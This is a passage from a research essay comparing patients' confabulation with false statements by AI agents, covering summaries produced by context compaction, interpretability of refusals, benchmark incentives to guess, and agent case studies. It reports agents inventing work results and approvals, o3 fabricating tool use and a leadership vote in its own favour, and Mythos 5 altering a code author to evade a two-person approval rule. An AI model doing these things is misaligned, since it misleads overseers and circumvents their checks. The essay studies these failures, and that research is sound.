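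In another of their cases, an agent had to remove calls to a function from one file but leave them in a second. It had finished the first file when compaction began. Like the to-do about movies, the instruction in the summary had lost a restriction, and it now called for removing the function everywhere. The agent did this, and the program broke.

Additions of this kind were a small share of the compaction failures in this study. About 90% were omissions, such as a summary that left out the one correct candidate from a list of three. Chen and colleagues argue that both kinds of error go unnoticed because, once the summary has replaced the history, every later step follows from it and the agent's behaviour looks coherent.

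Slipstream lets an agent continue for a few steps on its original history while another model summarises that history. A judge then compares the summary with what the agent did next. For example, if the summary names Hudson but the agent is still searching for Tom Thumb, the judge can detect the error. On coding tasks, 88% of errors affected the agent's behaviour within three steps, and on web searches all of them did so within two. In tests with two fairly small models, the method raised accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points over ordinary compaction.

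### Guesses that become findings

An entry can also be false because the summary states as fact something the agent only suspected. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for this error, among others, when they tested twelve models as summarisers in *CompAct-Bench*. For each of 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, they stopped a successful run partway through and had each model cut the history to about a tenth of its length. The same agent then continued from the summary.

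The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5. These figures somewhat overstate the damage from compaction, because the agent could take no more steps than the original run had needed, and because an agent that has solved a task three times may still fail it on the fourth attempt.

Some runs failed because the agent ran out of steps, and others because it stopped early. A summary that turned an unresolved hypothesis into an established fact preceded 56.7% of the early failures, compared with 46.0% of the runs that used up their steps. When a failed run followed a summary with a critical omission, the agent was 18.2 percentage points more likely to repeat work it had already done. These are associations among failed runs, and many summaries contained several errors, so the figures do not isolate what any one error causes. But it makes sense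 that an agent would stop early if its summary presented a guess as a result, and would repeat work if its summary left the result out.

Woolford and Suzuki examined one such change. A user had asked a coding agent why text copied from Pi contained unwanted line breaks. The agent worked out in its reasoning that an extension could intercept Pi's copy function, and decided to build one. The session was compacted before the agent had written any code. Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session from that moment 35 times with Pi's standard summariser. Every summary contained a negative statement about intercepting the copy function, and 26 flatly ruled it out. One also described a mechanism that did not exist, and at least nine misdescribed how Pi handles trailing spaces.

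Here, missing information does help to explain the error. The agent had stated its decision only in its reasoning, which Pi does not pass on, so the summariser received an investigation without a conclusion. Five of the 35 summaries said the question was open. The others added a conclusion, which is closer to gap-filling than most of what confabulating patients do. This evidence comes from a single session, though, which the researchers chose because an agent had already gone wrong in it after compaction.

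Summaries can also misstate what an agent is allowed to do. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, gave small models simulated office and coding tasks with an exact ledger of the agent's permissions. On new tasks, 1.2% of one model's summaries contained a restriction that did not exist, and 0.1% contained a nonexistent approval. For another model, the figures were 2.4% and 1.3%. These are minimum estimates, because readers examined only the summaries that an automatic filter had flagged.

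Chu traced 42 of the false approvals. In 18, someone had given an approval and then withdrawn it, but the summary still treated it as valid. In another 21, someone without authority had said the action was fine. Many invented restrictions began as guesses. In 46 of 64 cases from the development tasks, the agent had already connected the action with approval in its reasoning, often only as a possibility. The system prompt contained the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." When Chu replaced it with a sentence stating where such requirements come from, the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 5.0% to 1.8%. So at least some of these entries start before compaction, and the summary then makes them look official.

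### Why test scores may not fall

Summaries contain many errors, but compacting often barely lowers some agents' scores. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* by varying how early compaction began, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, on long tasks such as reproducing a machine-learning paper or rebuilding a program from scratch. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed, although GPT-5.4 compacted its history about 15 times per run at the lowest setting. An older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored about 0.60 on reproducing papers with late compaction but 0.38 with the earliest. The study covered only a few tasks per benchmark, and one of the three benchmarks gave results too variable to interpret.

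According to Salle and colleagues, scores stayed stable because the goal in these tasks never changes and the agent's work is saved in files on disk. If a summary is wrong about the code, the agent can open the code. Results from CompAct-Bench support this explanation. When compaction came three-quarters of the way through a task, the agent finished 86.1% of coding tasks but only 34.6% of web searches, where the evidence is mainly in the history. When compaction came a quarter of the way through coding tasks, the agent did slightly better with the files alone (66.7%) than with the files and a summary (64.0%).

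Rules are more easily lost, because they often exist only in the conversation. The program-rebuilding task had three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access, and no building on or wrapping the original. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary and 1.93 by the tenth compaction, even though the models were instructed to include constraints that should persist. The number of rules missing per summary ranged from 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Agents began cheating before the first compaction, so losing the rules did not explain when they started.

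The same pattern appeared in 44 real coding sessions, in which users had stated 269 constraints. Summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of the limits on what to touch. They contradicted only three constraints and left out the others that went wrong, so omission was again far more common than false statement.

A stable score is weak evidence that an agent's record is accurate. The agent may have read a false entry and corrected it by checking a file, or the score may not depend on the parts of the summary that were wrong.

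### How far this resembles patients' retold stories

Confabulating patients who retold fairy tales and Bible stories imported details from other stories and added some of their own. The replacement of Tom Thumb by Jeffrey Hudson looks very similar to the imported details, since a figure from elsewhere who fits the description takes the place of the right one and the account continues smoothly. The $531.00 and the non-existent mechanism in Pi resemble the added details.

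The lost restrictions resemble confabulation less closely. Anyone taking notes in a hurry might write "send the movie list" and forget the condition, so this error can happen without any special failure of checking. The tasks also differ. Examiners asked patients for a story and got false additions, whereas compaction prompts ask for plans, and many unsupported entries are plans written in response. A fair comparison would leave out the to-dos and count only statements about what happened.

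The patients also had to find the story in long-term memory, whereas the summariser that wrote "Jeffrey Hudson" had just received the history in which the agent identified Tom Thumb, though it may have failed to use the right passage. This case is therefore more like Gilboa's test with ready-made sentences, which required hardly any search.

Even the most common errors of patients and summarisers are only superficially alike. Patients usually fail by giving no answer, and summarisers by leaving something out. A patient who says "I don't know" alerts the listener to the gap, so the listener can look elsewhere, but a reader can't tell from a summary that something is missing unless the program requires the summariser to mark omissions.

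The rival theories of confabulation predicted different patterns of false entries, and examples of several now exist. The entries recording withdrawn approvals were once true, which fits a failure to filter out the past. The guesses about approval that became requirements are errors about source. The invented mechanism fits a general failure to reject false content. But these examples come from different models, prompts and tasks, so they don't show whether one summariser is prone to all of these errors or each model has its own weakness. An experimenter could find out by giving the same summariser a set of histories that each contain one trap: a withdrawn approval, an untested guess, a killed process, or a name that resembles a more famous one.

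## Whether a language model can tell that it does not know

When Pi withheld the agent's reasoning from the summariser, most summaries stated a conclusion instead of leaving the question open. A model can leave a gap in a record only if some internal signal that information is missing affects what it writes. In people, the feeling of rightness gives an early warning that a retrieved memory is wrong. Researchers have found signals in language models that have a partly similar function, though mostly in short answers to factual questions.

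### A refusal that familiar names switch off

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. A model used this way will complete almost any sentence. When researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without presenting them as a user's question, it continued with pickleball. It had no information about anyone of that name, but a sport was the most likely continuation. When they asked about Batkin's sport as a user would, the model apologised and said it could find no definite record of him, because later training had taught it to decline.

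In 2025 the researchers traced this difference inside the model. They broke its internal activity down into features, patterns that each respond to a recognisable kind of content, and mapped how the features strengthen or weaken one another. One group of features makes the model more likely to say that it can't answer. The format of a conversation with a user alone activates this group, so the model declines by default. Names also activate features for unfamiliar names by default, which strengthen the refusal.

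If the user asks about Michael Jordan instead, the features for Jordan activate other features that represent known people and known answers. These features suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball".

The researchers tested this explanation by changing the activity directly. When they turned up the known-answer features during the question about Batkin, the model stopped declining to answer and named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Turning the same features down during the question about Jordan sometimes made it answer with words such as "Hypothetical", as if it were unsure.

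However, turning up the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have interesting effects. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. They also studied just one small model, now several generations old, and chose examples where their method gave a clear picture.

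Independent evidence supports the basic idea, however. Ferrando and colleagues, in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), had already found internal patterns that distinguish known from unknown people and things. By changing these patterns, they could make a model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent details about things it would otherwise decline to discuss. They identified the patterns in a pretrained model, but the same patterns also controlled refusals in the version trained for conversation, which suggests that the later training reused an existing signal.

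### Recognising the name without knowing the answer

The Anthropic researchers also asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a lesser-known researcher, it said it could not confidently name one.

The known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though less strongly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them heavily, the model eventually declined to answer. When they activated the same features for Batson, it invented a paper. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to weaken the model's refusal, even though the model could not produce a correct title.

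Moscovitch's patient made a similar error when he confabulated about Toronto landmarks that he recognised but knew less well. In both cases, recognition seems to have encouraged an answer without the knowledge to support it. The evidence from the model is stronger in one respect, because researchers could change the signal and watch the answer change, which nobody has done with the feeling of rightness in a patient.

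Familiarity cannot explain every invention, though. If it were the only cause, models should invent least when a user asks about something that does not exist. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on non-existent concepts, found that models treat these much like rare real ones, and it cites earlier studies in which models invented more about rarer concepts. An invented medical term might still seem familiar because its parts are, or the default refusal might work better for people's names than for technical terms. The experiments on Claude do not distinguish between these explanations.

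### Disowning a word

A model might also check an answer after it has appeared. To study this, Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, wrote an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply (called prefilling) and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Models typically called it an accident.

A model could reach this verdict just by noticing that "bread" makes no sense in the conversation. To test whether it also used its own earlier activity, Lindsey changed that activity but not the text. Lindsey first recorded the model's activity just before it answered a request to talk about bread, and subtracted its average activity for 100 other words to get a pattern for "bread". When Lindsey added this pattern to the activity that preceded the inserted reply, Claude Opus 4.1 tended to accept the word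 as intentional.

The model also made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind. In the "bread" example, it then recognised that its explanation was bizarre and backed away from it. In another example, the explanation was more plausible and the model asserted it confidently. H.W.'s story about adopting his children may have arisen in much the same way.

Lindsey repeated the experiment with 50 random pairs of sentences and words. Adding the pattern after the inserted word, while the model read the question about it, did not have a similar effect. The model could still copy out the original sentence, so adding the pattern had not overwritten what the model read. These controls suggest that the model compared the word with a trace of what it had been about to say.

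The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and it depended on altering the model's processing at the right stage, slightly past the halfway point. Many other models showed a weaker effect. In a separate test, Lindsey told models that a "thought" might have been inserted into their activity and asked whether they noticed one. With the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the inserted concept about 20% of the time. The standard models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion. A report of an inserted thought was therefore informative, but the lack of a report did not show that nothing had been inserted.

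Later work supports a more limited version of this ability. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) extensively repeated the inserted-thought test on large open-source models. These models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they could not reliably say what it was. In those cases, they tended to name common, concrete things that nobody had inserted. This is quite similar to a person sensing that a memory is wrong without being able to say why, and the models could then confabulate a reason.

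*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) argues that models trained further after pretraining recognise and react to their own writing. In one test, researchers tell Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that there is a 50% chance that they wrote the beginning of its answer. The model completes the answer, looks for signs such as a sudden change of style, and judges who wrote the beginning. A correct judgement alone would not show that the model had consulted its earlier activity, because an outside reader could notice the same change of style. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues warn in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that many safety tests rely on such prefilled text and may be less valid if models recognise it.

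Even a reliable check of this kind would miss most false entries in an agent's record. It compares a word with what the model was about to write, and a summariser that invents a test result was about to write that result. H.W. likewise meant what he said about his marriage. Compaction is a further obstacle, because a model computes its internal activity from the text in its context window. Once the program has removed the old history, the agent that reads the summary can no longer consult the activity that went with it.

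### What agents do when a file is missing

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, tested agents on tasks where a necessary fact was unavailable. Each task had eight independent parts, each with three program files that depended on one secret number stored in a separate file. Four tests checked each part, for a total of 32. For some parts, the researchers withheld the number by deleting its file or replacing the file's contents with a useless stub of the same length. They hid the tests from the agents because the tests would have revealed the numbers.

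Each missing number caused exactly the four tests that depended on it to fail. With two, four, six and eight numbers missing, the median agent passed 24, 16, 8 and 0 of the 32 tests. Agents could not avoid these failures, because they had no way to work out a random number. But they could still report that a number was missing, and Mohammadi and colleagues examined how often they did so when all eight files were gone.

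| Agent program | Model | Said it was blocked | Created a missing file | Otherwise carried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Opus | 8 of 8 | none | none |
| Claude Code | Fable | 6 of 8 | none | 2 of 8 |
| Claude Code | Sonnet | 2 of 8 | none | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Code | Haiku | 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5 | none | none | 8 of 8 |
| opencode | GLM-5.2 | none | none | 6 of 6 |

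In total, agents said they were blocked in 17 of 46 trials, created a missing file in three and carried on in 26. The differences between models matter more than these totals. The four Claude models worked in the same program, so the program alone cannot explain why Opus always stopped and Haiku stopped once. With only eight trials each, Opus's true rate of stopping could be as low as 69% and GPT-5's as high as 31% at the usual 5% threshold, but even these limits are far apart.

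The researchers then ran 96 more trials with Haiku, which reported being blocked in 13.5% of them. In half of the 96 trials, a placeholder marked the value as deliberately withheld for an experiment. This made no detectable difference. Haiku reported being blocked in 8 of 48 trials in one condition and 5 of 48 in the other. Marking an omission in a summary may therefore not be enough to stop a model like Haiku from guessing.

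An invented file can also mislead anyone who monitors the agent. Mohammadi and colleagues scored how much of the necessary material an agent had read before making a change. They initially counted files that agents had written themselves to replace missing ones, which produced a perfect score of 1.0 even though none of the real numbers was available. The score fell to zero once they excluded those files.

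In another experiment, agents had the right information but had learned something different in training. The researchers changed some of the names in Pydantic, a widely used Python library. When they changed five names, agents used the new name consistently for 30% of them. When they changed ten or 19, agents did so for only 18% and more often mixed old and new names. Agents also wrote some names that belonged to neither version. Knowledge from training had overridden or mixed with the information in the task, so a false statement can come from strong familiarity as well as from missing knowledge.

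### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers train and select models in ways that encourage guessing. During pretraining, a model can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper's theory predicts that a pretrained model will give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays.

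Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests give no credit for that. Suppose a model is asked for 1,000 birthdays it does not know. If it guesses a random date each time, it should give about 3 correct answers (1,000/365) and 997 false ones, whereas it would get none right by declining every question. A developer who chooses models by their number of correct answers will therefore prefer the one that guesses.

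OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The last column below shows what the score per 100 questions would be if one point were subtracted for each wrong answer.

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | −51 |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

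Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how sure it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty to match. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns one and "I don't know" earns zero. For a model whose chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for guessing is positive only if p, the probability of being right, is greater than the threshold t. When t is 75%, a mistake loses three points, so a model that is 40% sure would average 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points per guess, compared with +0.4 under ordinary marking.

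A follow-up article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tested four leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on SimpleQA. In one condition, each model answered twice and declined if it judged that its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but lowered accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini, so the models would have scored lower on an ordinary leaderboard. When the questions stated the scoring rules, the same precaution improved every model's score. Models also declined more often as the stated penalty for errors rose, but not often enough. Without the precaution, all four scored below zero when the penalty was three or nine points, so they would have done better by never answering.

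The incentive to guess exists for agents too. Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. One of these was SWE-bench, in which agents repair software and each repair is graded by running tests. An agent that reports a missing file and stops scores zero, the same as one that makes up the contents. Yet Opus consistently stopped in Mohammadi's experiment, so a developer can evidently produce a model that stops despite this incentive, at least when it is so obvious that information is missing.

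Confabulating patients usually say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. They can apparently notice when a memory search has found nothing, but they fail to reject a wrong memory when it finds one. The agents that made up missing values failed at the first of these tasks, which most patients can do. The old theory that confabulation fills gaps in memory therefore describes these agents better than it describes the patients.

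### Rightness or only familiarity

The signal that Claude uses for names is fast and acts before Claude answers, but it is probably a poor match for the feeling of rightness. That feeling concerns a particular memory that has already come to mind, whereas Claude's signal responds to the name in the question. Lindsey notes that the signal seems to work separately from the mechanisms that retrieve information about the person. The signal is closer to the sense of knowing an answer without being able to produce it, which Asher Koriat explained by the amount of related information that comes to mind. Claude had plenty of related information about Karpathy, but no correct title.

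The model's response to prefilled words is more like a check on a finished answer. The difference is that the model checks whether a word matches what it was about to say, and a matching word can still be false.

It is not obvious how either signal would catch an invented entry such as "all tests pass". An agent that has spent hours on a project has seen its files and functions many times, so a signal based on familiarity might make the agent more likely to answer even when it has no test result. This is a guess, because the experiments on names tested facts learned in training, and the same features may not respond to events in an agent's history.

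An experimenter could test whether familiarity leads a summariser to invent results by giving it a history that mentions one file dozens of times and another only once, with no test results for either. If it does, summaries should contain invented results more often for the first file. With access to the model's internal activity, the experimenter could then turn down the known-answer features while the model writes and see whether it reports that neither file has a test result.

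## Acting on a false account and defending it when challenged

A false account can do more harm once someone acts on it. Schnider's retired psychiatrist kept leaving therapy to see patients, and the young lawyer with encephalitis searched the hospital for her files. Their surroundings should have shown them they were wrong. The psychiatrist was herself receiving therapy, and the lawyer never met the judges and colleagues she expected, yet both women still insisted that they had work to do.

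*Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* describes 20 patients who all acted on false memories. Those who could move normally tried to go out or go to work, and needed supervision to stop them escaping. Patients with paralysis or similar problems also tried to get up for work or housework, and had to wear restraints to prevent falls. Fifteen of the 20 insisted that there were two of something, such as two houses or two hospitals. A patient with such a belief could explain away almost any contradiction. For example, if he noticed that a bathroom was not his own, he could conclude that he had another one.

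Acting on a false account is strong evidence that the patient believes it. Someone who only wanted to hide a gap in his memory would have no reason to climb out of bed on a paralysed leg.

### Why correction often fails

On the retrieval account, a false memory feels as right as a true one, so the patient has no more reason to doubt it than a healthy person has to doubt a true memory. Schnider's explanation is that the patient does not learn when expected events fail to happen. He adds that these patients act on ideas unrelated to the present as obstinately as on ideas that concern it. Amnesia probably makes matters worse, because a patient who accepts a correction may forget it within hours, while the old habit remains.

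A challenge also gives the patient a new fact to explain. He can give up the memory, reject the fact, or find a story that keeps both. H.W. kept both with his secondary confabulation about adopting his children. The challenge can also come from the patient's own situation. M.G. thought he was healthy but found himself waiting for a brain scan, which he explained with an imaginary friend. The reasoning in these stories is fairly ordinary, but their implausibility does unusually little to make the patient doubt the memory they protect.

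Occasional, unsystematic correction may even reinforce confabulation, according to the treatment trial, though this rests mainly on two earlier treatments of single patients. One possible reason is that a vague objection prompts the patient to produce another story, which he may then remember.

Many confabulating patients do not know that their memory is impaired, a kind of unawareness that neurologists call anosognosia. A man who knows that his memory is poor has a reason to believe his wife's account over his own. Without that knowledge, he thinks she is making a strange mistake, and he may see no point in keeping a diary. But unawareness can't be the whole explanation, because a patient can know that his memory is unreliable without knowing which memories are false. A.G., the Alzheimer's patient who complained about his memory, was still certain that his sister was stealing from him.

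### The shopkeeper's meeting with security

For about a month in spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose stock, set prices and talked to customers. It kept notes because the full history of the shop would not fit in its context window. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports on the experiment.

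On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. There was no such person. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius replied irritably and threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the cartoon address of the Simpsons, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs.

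The next morning Claudius announced that it would deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It eventually realized that it was April Fool's Day, and it recorded in its notes a meeting with security at which it was told that someone had modified it to believe it was a real person, as a joke. The meeting never took place, and the episode was not a joke. Claudius gave the employees this explanation, then went back to running the shop and stopped claiming to be a person.

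The sequence closely resembles H.W.'s interview. The conversation with Sarah was the original error, and Claudius invented more as people challenged it. Like the adoptions in H.W.'s story, the meeting reconciled conflicting things, here Claudius's claims to be human and the fact that it was software. But the meeting gave Claudius a way to abandon a false belief, while H.W.'s story protected his.

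Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered. Claudius had been told in its instructions that it was a digital agent, so it had the relevant information. The instructions also described it as the owner of the business and included some misleading details, such as that it was using email when it was really using Slack. Anthropic describes the episode as a slide into role-playing a human, which is a serious alternative to any comparison with memory. Shop owners in ordinary writing sign contracts and deliver goods, and a model that has begun to write as a shop owner will tend to continue.

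In a second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), the shop did much better. It ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and had better tools and stricter procedures. Many of the remaining errors happened because Claudius believed people too readily. During a vote on a name for the shop's new AI manager, one employee, without evidence, convinced Claudius that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius eventually announced that a staff member called Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the project's organisers had to intervene.

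The agents were also easier to correct. They agreed to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, but the manager cancelled the plan when an employee explained that US law bans such contracts. Claudius backed down when someone pointed out that it had no authority to hire a security officer. The agents may have accepted these corrections for the same reason they accepted a false vote count, since Anthropic attributes many of their problems to being trained to be helpful.

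### A laptop that o3 did not have

In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often described actions it could not have taken. When a user asked for a random prime number and then questioned the answer, o3 claimed to have tested the number with a Python program and supplied the supposed output, although it had no tool for running code. The number was divisible by 3. The model then blamed a copying error and said it had found a genuine prime but could not recover it because it had closed the program. In other conversations, it claimed to have run code on its own laptop.

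Transluce suggested several causes, including the loss of o3's earlier reasoning. Models like o3 write private reasoning before each reply, and in this setup that reasoning was no longer available when the user sent the next message. If the user asked how o3 had reached an answer, the model's context contained the answer but not the steps. The model could either reply that it did not know or produce a plausible reconstruction, and its training may have favoured the reconstruction.

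This hypothesis explains well why o3 kept adding detail under questioning, and it closely resembles Woolford and Suzuki's finding about summaries written without the agent's reasoning. But it cannot explain everything, because o3 did not need a record of its reasoning to work out that it had no laptop.

Later results also suggest that models can do better with the same information. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises an Anthropic test from April 2026 that included requests for things the model had no tool to do. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided inventing anything in 26.0% of these cases, Opus 4.5 in 35.1%, and Claude Mythos Preview in 84.8%. Earlier models often wrote out imaginary tool calls and their results, as though they had really queried a database. Mythos Preview typically explained that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. If the older models had the same information about their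 tools, they failed to use it.

### Two contradictory notes in one memory

AI Village is a long-running experiment in which models from several companies each have a computer and share a group chat. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how its Claude agents promoted a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. One charity, Heifer International, sent rejections to two of them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" the tool.

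Over dozens of emails, the agents said that Heifer found the tool valuable, that it had tested how fast the tool loaded, and finally that it was deploying the tool worldwide. Claude Opus 4.1 had correctly understood its own rejection. Its memory file, included with every prompt, contained both this rejection and Sonnet's claim of support, yet Opus repeated the claim and added to it. Tekofsky found no stated intention to lie in the agents' reasoning.

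o3 gave a different kind of false report in the same experiment. When users asked for the result of a vote on whether it should remain the leader, it invented a result in its own favour. Claude Sonnet 3.7 counted the votes and found 9 of 13 against, and o3 gave up the position. A patient who walks out of therapy to see imaginary patients does not usually yield to a count.

### What an admission is worth

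More recent agents sometimes admit at once that a report was false. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists a security finding based on a test that the model never ran. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), Mythos 5 opened a session to investigate whether two stored credentials could be confused, did nothing in it, and then reported that one customer's requests could use another's credentials. After the user objected, it confirmed that the session contained no events and wrote, "the truth is we never looked".

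In another case, Mythos 5 told a user that it had verified a change "end-to-end" after running only static checks and simulations. The program failed when the user ran it. Anthropic reviewed 886 sessions from everyday internal use and found 16 untrue claims of finished or verified work, along with three invented details. More often, the model stated an unverified guess as fact, which it did in 41 instances. Claude itself screened the sessions, so these counts may miss some errors.

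The *Failure Log* concludes that Mythos 5 made many of its mistakes knowingly. The model's admission about the security test does not support this. It shows that the model could recognise the error once someone had questioned it and the empty session was in view, but the model may still have overlooked the problem when it wrote the report. A model's explanation of its own mistake may also be a plausible reconstruction, like o3's.

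OpenAI's work on confessions shows that a model can admit to inventions it never made. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken a shortcut. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives results for a version of GPT-5 on five tests of hallucination. The model invented something and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, and invented something without admitting it in 2.9%, so it confessed to about 93% of its inventions. In another 11% of cases it confessed to an invention it had not made, and in 42.2% it neither invented nor confessed to anything. About a fifth of its answers without inventions therefore came with a false confession.

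An experimenter who wants to learn from an agent's admissions should therefore challenge its true statements too. If the agent withdraws true statements just as readily, its admissions only show that it tends to agree with whoever challenges it.

### What sincerity would require

We accept that patients are sincere because they act on what they say, even when it harms them, and usually gain nothing from the falsehood. Both are weaker evidence of sincerity in a model. Claudius acted on its story by writing to security, but a model playing a character also acts in character. The exaggerations in the emails about Heifer would impress other charities, which looks like lying, but Fotopoulou's patients also changed stories to make themselves look better, without intending to deceive.

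A more useful question is what information the model had when it wrote a false report and how it used that information. The model may have had no representation of the truth in its text or internal activity. It may have represented the truth but not used it. Or it may have used the truth to construct a falsehood that served a purpose, which would be strategic deception. H.W.'s account contradicted things he knew about his children, so a model that represented the truth without using it could still be confabulating, but one that deceived strategically would not be.

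Missing information is the most plausible explanation for acting on a false account when a program has deleted that information. AI Village's o3 tended to invent placeholder data when it could not find real data, and later treated the placeholders as real. Tekofsky suspects that compressing o3's memory had removed the information that they were fake.

There is better direct evidence that agents fail to use information they have. Opus 4.1 had its rejection from Heifer available but did not use it. *The Best Lack All Conviction* describes Claude agents in the Village that mistook other Claude models' actions for their own, although version numbers in the text could have shown them which model had acted. In July 2026 Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

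Agents also state falsehoods strategically. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports a review of 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning, which found 64 cases where an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so. In a clear example involving a record, Mythos 5 needed two people to approve some code because an agent had written it, so it changed the listed author to the human user, which would have reduced the requirement to one. It described the plan in its reasoning, and a permission check stopped it. In September 2026 Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false more often than other recent Claude models did, though monitoring of its actual use found no long-term strategic deception.

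An agent may be insincere even if its written reasoning states no plan to deceive. Anthropic's research on reasoning models found that their written reasoning often leaves out things that influenced their answers. Examining a model's internal activity can reveal more. In *The worst of us*, Betteridge quotes Anthropic's finding that patterns associated with concealment and manipulation were active in early versions of Mythos Preview during some misbehaviour, even where the written reasoning was ambiguous.

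### Tests that separate the explanations

No single test is decisive, but the three explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes one thing at a time.

| Test | Truth missing | Truth available but unused | Strategic deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the deleted history or reasoning | The error usually disappears | The error often remains | The error remains |
| Show a fresh copy of the model the same text and ask only whether the report is accurate | It still cannot tell | It usually finds the error | It finds the error if it has no reason to hide it |
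| Change what the model gains from the false report | Little change | Little change | Falsehoods become more or less common |
| Examine internal activity while it writes | No sign of the truth | Signs of the truth | Signs of the truth and of concealment |

The most useful experiment for o3 would be to give it back its earlier reasoning before asking how it had tested the prime. If it still described a Python program, the deletion of its reasoning would not explain the claim. For Opus 4.1, an experimenter could remove Sonnet's note about Heifer's support and keep the rejection. If the agent's emails were then accurate, that would suggest the conflicting note had overridden the truth. If the agent still exaggerated, and did so more when it had more to gain from a reply, strategic deception would become a more likely explanation.

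The result would still need support from the other tests, because motives can bias a report without any plan to deceive. In the dispute over OpenAI's earlier model o1, for example, *Why is o1 so deceptive?* discusses references that o1 made up, and argues that the model, if asked, would have said that the user wanted real ones. This establishes that the model had relevant knowledge, but not that it consulted this knowledge and decided to deceive.

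### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit

"Hallucination" is the usual name for invented statements by language models, but its meaning has become very broad. According to a complaint on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the word first referred to things made up from nothing but now covers any error, even an accurate summary of a misleading web page.

Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation: The Surprising Value of Large Language Model Hallucinations*, set out the case for the term "confabulation". Following Smith and colleagues, they object that a hallucination is a false perception, so the word suggests that a model has sensory experiences. They also cite Emsley's view that "confabulation" is more considerate of people with mental illness and better conveys the lack of malicious intent. But when Brender debated Hatem and colleagues, the two sides had to weigh the stigma attached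 to "hallucination" against the human qualities that "confabulation" attributes to a model.

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater rejected both "hallucination" and "confabulation" in their 2024 article *ChatGPT is bullshit*, arguing that the words wrongly imply that a model normally tries to report the truth and occasionally fails. They use "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense, for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it.

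Their term fits o3's account of the lost prime fairly well. It fits language models in general less well, because Claude has internal signals that make it decline questions about unfamiliar people, and Mythos Preview usually admits when it lacks a tool. Those models' outputs depend on whether they have the information, although training for approval or high scores can override this.

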